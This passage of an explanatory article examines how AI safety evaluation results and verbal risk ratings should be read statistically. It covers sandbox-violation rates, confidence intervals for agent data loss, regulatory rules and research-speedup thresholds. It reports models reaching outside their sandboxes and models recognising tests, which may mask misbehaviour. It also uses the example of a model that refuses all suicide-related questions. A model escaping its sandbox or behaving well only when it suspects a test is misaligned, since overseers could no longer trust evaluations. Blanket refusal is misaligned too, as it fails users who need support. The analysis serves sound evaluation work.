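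Anthropic ran Siren without its products' safeguards and warns that the rates don't estimate how often such behaviour happens in real use. The rates also depend heavily on instructions: when the researchers described the sandbox and its rules to the models, the share that reached outside fell roughly tenfold, to about 2% or less. Sampling error moves the 3.1% by only about a quarter in either direction. Anthropic also can't tell how much of the good behaviour is due to models suspecting a test, as Sonnet 5.5 did in 67% of scenarios.

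### Monitored use and risk in words

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 gives one rate as "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions", where a completion is one output from the model. Anthropic found no instances of several other behaviours. Such figures avoid the problem of artificial scenarios, but their meaning depends on how many completions the company monitored. Either no cases in 30,000 completions or 9,000 cases in 100 million would support an upper limit of 0.01%, though users would regard these results quite differently. A report of no instances also depends on how many real cases the monitor catches.

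Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, states the probabilities in its main claims in words. One claim is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", meaning that the models probably don't have serious hidden faults in their aims that affect their behaviour generally. The report supports this with four narrower claims. It judges such misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models and, separately, on the company's alignment assessment, and "somewhat unlikely" based on each of two arguments about training.

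Whether four such claims together justify "very unlikely" depends on how much evidence they share. Suppose "unlikely" means 10% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, and each is the probability that someone starting from even odds would reach from that evidence alone. If the four bodies of evidence are independent, the combined probability is about 0.2%. If they all rest on the same observations, it is no lower than 10%. Two of the claims would share an error if, for example, earlier and current models had both behaved well because they recognised the tests. Anthropic lists undetected evaluation awareness among the report's limitations. The company rates catastrophic harm from such misalignment as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If that means 70%, the chance of misalignment whose harm would not be mitigated is between 0.07% and 3%.

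Verbal ratings are also hard to compare over time. On June 25, Anthropic corrected the alignment risk in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 from "low" to "very low". In November it rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as "low". If the two ratings describe the same risk, it rose by one step while the rate of sandbox violations fell from 39% to 3.1%. Both can be true, since a more capable model can do more harm with each violation and Mythos 5.2 is better at spotting tests. But readers can't tell whether one step means the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold.

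An older critique, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, objects that companies seldom explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate that a model is safe. The complaint still applies in part. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's review of the latest system card, asks what result in the biology tests would have made Anthropic conclude that the model had crossed the next danger threshold. In one of those tests, an exercise with bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. The exact interval for that share is 54% to 96%, which is of little use for a decision unless Anthropic has said in advance what share would be too high.

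### What the EU and California ask for

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A "combination" need not be a product, so the definition allows the full set of scenarios that Kaplan and Garrick wanted. It does not cover uncertainty about the probability itself.

A Code of Practice sets out how providers of the most advanced general-purpose models can meet their duties under the Act. Companies that sign it agree to model each systemic risk and estimate its probability and severity. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that experts don't agree on what they are. The Code accepts estimates in many forms, including a probability distribution, a range or a word such as "moderate". A company can therefore comply without publishing a number, let alone an interval. The Code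 deals with uncertainty most directly in its rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, which require a safety margin to allow for the limitations of the company's own assessment but let the company choose the size of that margin.

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish the thresholds and methods they use to assess these risks, and summarise the assessments when they release a new model. The law sets no probability at which a risk becomes material and does not require a margin of error, so engineers cannot calculate how much testing would demonstrate compliance, although they can for airliners.

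### Deciding whether an agent meets a limit

Suppose a regulator did set a limit, allowing a coding agent to lose data in at most 0.1% of tasks, and a developer runs 1,000 tasks without a loss. The best estimate of the loss rate is 0%, but the 95% upper bound is 0.3%, so the test does not show compliance. Showing compliance would take about 3,000 tasks without a loss. After 1,000, the probability that the agent exceeds the limit is still 37% with a uniform prior and 16% with the Jeffreys prior.

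The regulator could base its decision on the best estimate and approve any agent with at most one loss in 1,000 tasks. Or it could use the upper bound and approve only agents with no losses in 3,000 tasks. The table shows how often each rule would approve agents with different true loss rates.

| True rate of data loss | Approved on the best estimate | Approved on the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 74% |
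| 0.05% | 91% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 5% |
| 0.2% | 41% | 0.2% |
| 0.3% | 20% | 0.01% |

If developers or regulators accept an agent whenever the best estimate of its failure rate is below the limit, they will accept one in five agents whose true rate is three times the limit. Requiring the upper bound to be below the limit would instead lead them to reject 78% of agents whose true rate is half the limit. A longer test reduces both errors, but some agent tasks cost hundreds of dollars each, so running 3,000 of them could cost more than a small developer can afford.

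The better rule depends on what happens after a refusal. If nobody uses an agent in the meantime, refusal causes only a delay, and the upper bound is the natural choice when losing a database is expensive. But suppose customers already use an older agent that loses data in 0.5% of tasks. At 100,000 tasks a day, it causes 500 losses daily, while the new agent would cause 300 even at its upper bound of 0.3%. The upper-bound rule would keep the worse agent in service until the developer finished the other 2,000 tests.

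The two rules also give developers different incentives. An agent that loses data in 1% of tasks has a 37% chance of getting through 100 tests without a loss, and the best estimate of its loss rate would then be 0%. In 1,000 tests, it would have about a one in 2,000 chance of losing data at most once. A developer who expects the decision to rest on the best estimate therefore gains from testing less, unless the regulator fixes the number of tests. Business Standard notes that much of the testing is still done inside the companies, which lets them choose how many tests to run. If the decision rests on the upper bound, an agent can never pass on a small test, because 100 tasks without a loss leave rates up to 3% possible.

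Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for models that double the speed of the company's own AI research, and Anthropic said it believed Mythos 5.2 did not reach it. thezvi quotes an estimated speedup of 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and adds that 32 of 100 refits of the statistical model reached 2 or more. thezvi argues that a company that can't rule out a factor of 2 must act as if the model has reached it. This seems right if the threshold is meant to trigger precautions before the danger arrives, although the same rule would trigger them for a harmless model if the measurement were poor enough.

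Anthropic's policy applies when the company "observes or expects" the acceleration. The day after the release, the company disclosed in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The interval therefore did not determine whether the threshold was met. METR had also estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 for a later internal model and thought it could be as high as 3, a wider margin above the estimate than the statistical interval allows.

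### Anthropic's recommendations and what an interval leaves out

On November 13, Anthropic published recommendations for safety evaluations. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company as saying that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Anthropic wants developers to define what they are measuring before they test, check AI graders against human judgement, and report uncertainty so that readers can tell a real improvement from noise. By that last standard, the difference between 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5 is too small to distinguish from noise.

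Anthropic also recommends testing whole conversations, because users often extract harmful information gradually. According to Business Standard, it fails a model that gives an inappropriate response at any point in a simulated conversation. The failure rate therefore depends on whether failures are counted per reply or per conversation. A model that fails in 1% of replies, independently, fails in 4.9% of five-reply conversations, and in more if the later questions are harder to handle. In separate guidance, Anthropic lists common faults that include having a model grade itself or a related model, which may share its blind spots.

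Anthropic's first review of its cybersecurity tests found three incidents in 141,006 runs. BTW Media objected to turning this result into a percentage because the runs differed in model, configuration and opportunity to cause harm, so a rate with many decimal places would be "false precision". An exact confidence interval, from about one in 228,000 to one in 16,000, would not solve this problem because it would treat the runs as interchangeable and independent. It would also assume that the review had found every incident, although Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one that the review missed.

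Some faults can be offset with more tests. If a grader catches a share $Se$ of real failures, related tests produce a design effect $D$, and the regulator wants a safety margin of $m$, then showing that a failure rate is below a limit $L$ takes roughly

$$n \approx \frac{3\,D\,m}{Se\,L}$$

tests in which the grader finds no failure. With a limit of 0.1%, a grader that catches 70% of losses, a design effect of 3.4 and a threefold margin, the 3,000 tests become about 44,000. The result is only as good as the values of $D$, $m$ and $Se$, but it shows how little 1,000 clean tasks prove even when the test measures the right thing.

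More tests don't help when the test measures the wrong thing. Anthropic gives the example of a model that refuses every question about suicide and self-harm. If it refused all 1,000 questions in a test, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers would be 0.3%, even though it would have failed every user who needed support. The same problem affects tests of dangerous capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. A model that fails 3,000 attempts at a cyberattack may succeed when someone gives it better tools, and an interval calculated from the failures would not account for that possibility.

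*Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes that developers state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations as part of any safety plan or regulation. The coding agent's developer would have to declare that the test tasks resemble customers' tasks, that the grader catches 70% of losses, and that the agent behaves the same way when it suspects a test. A critic who thinks the grader catches only 35% could put that figure into the formula and ask for 88,000 tests instead of 44,000.
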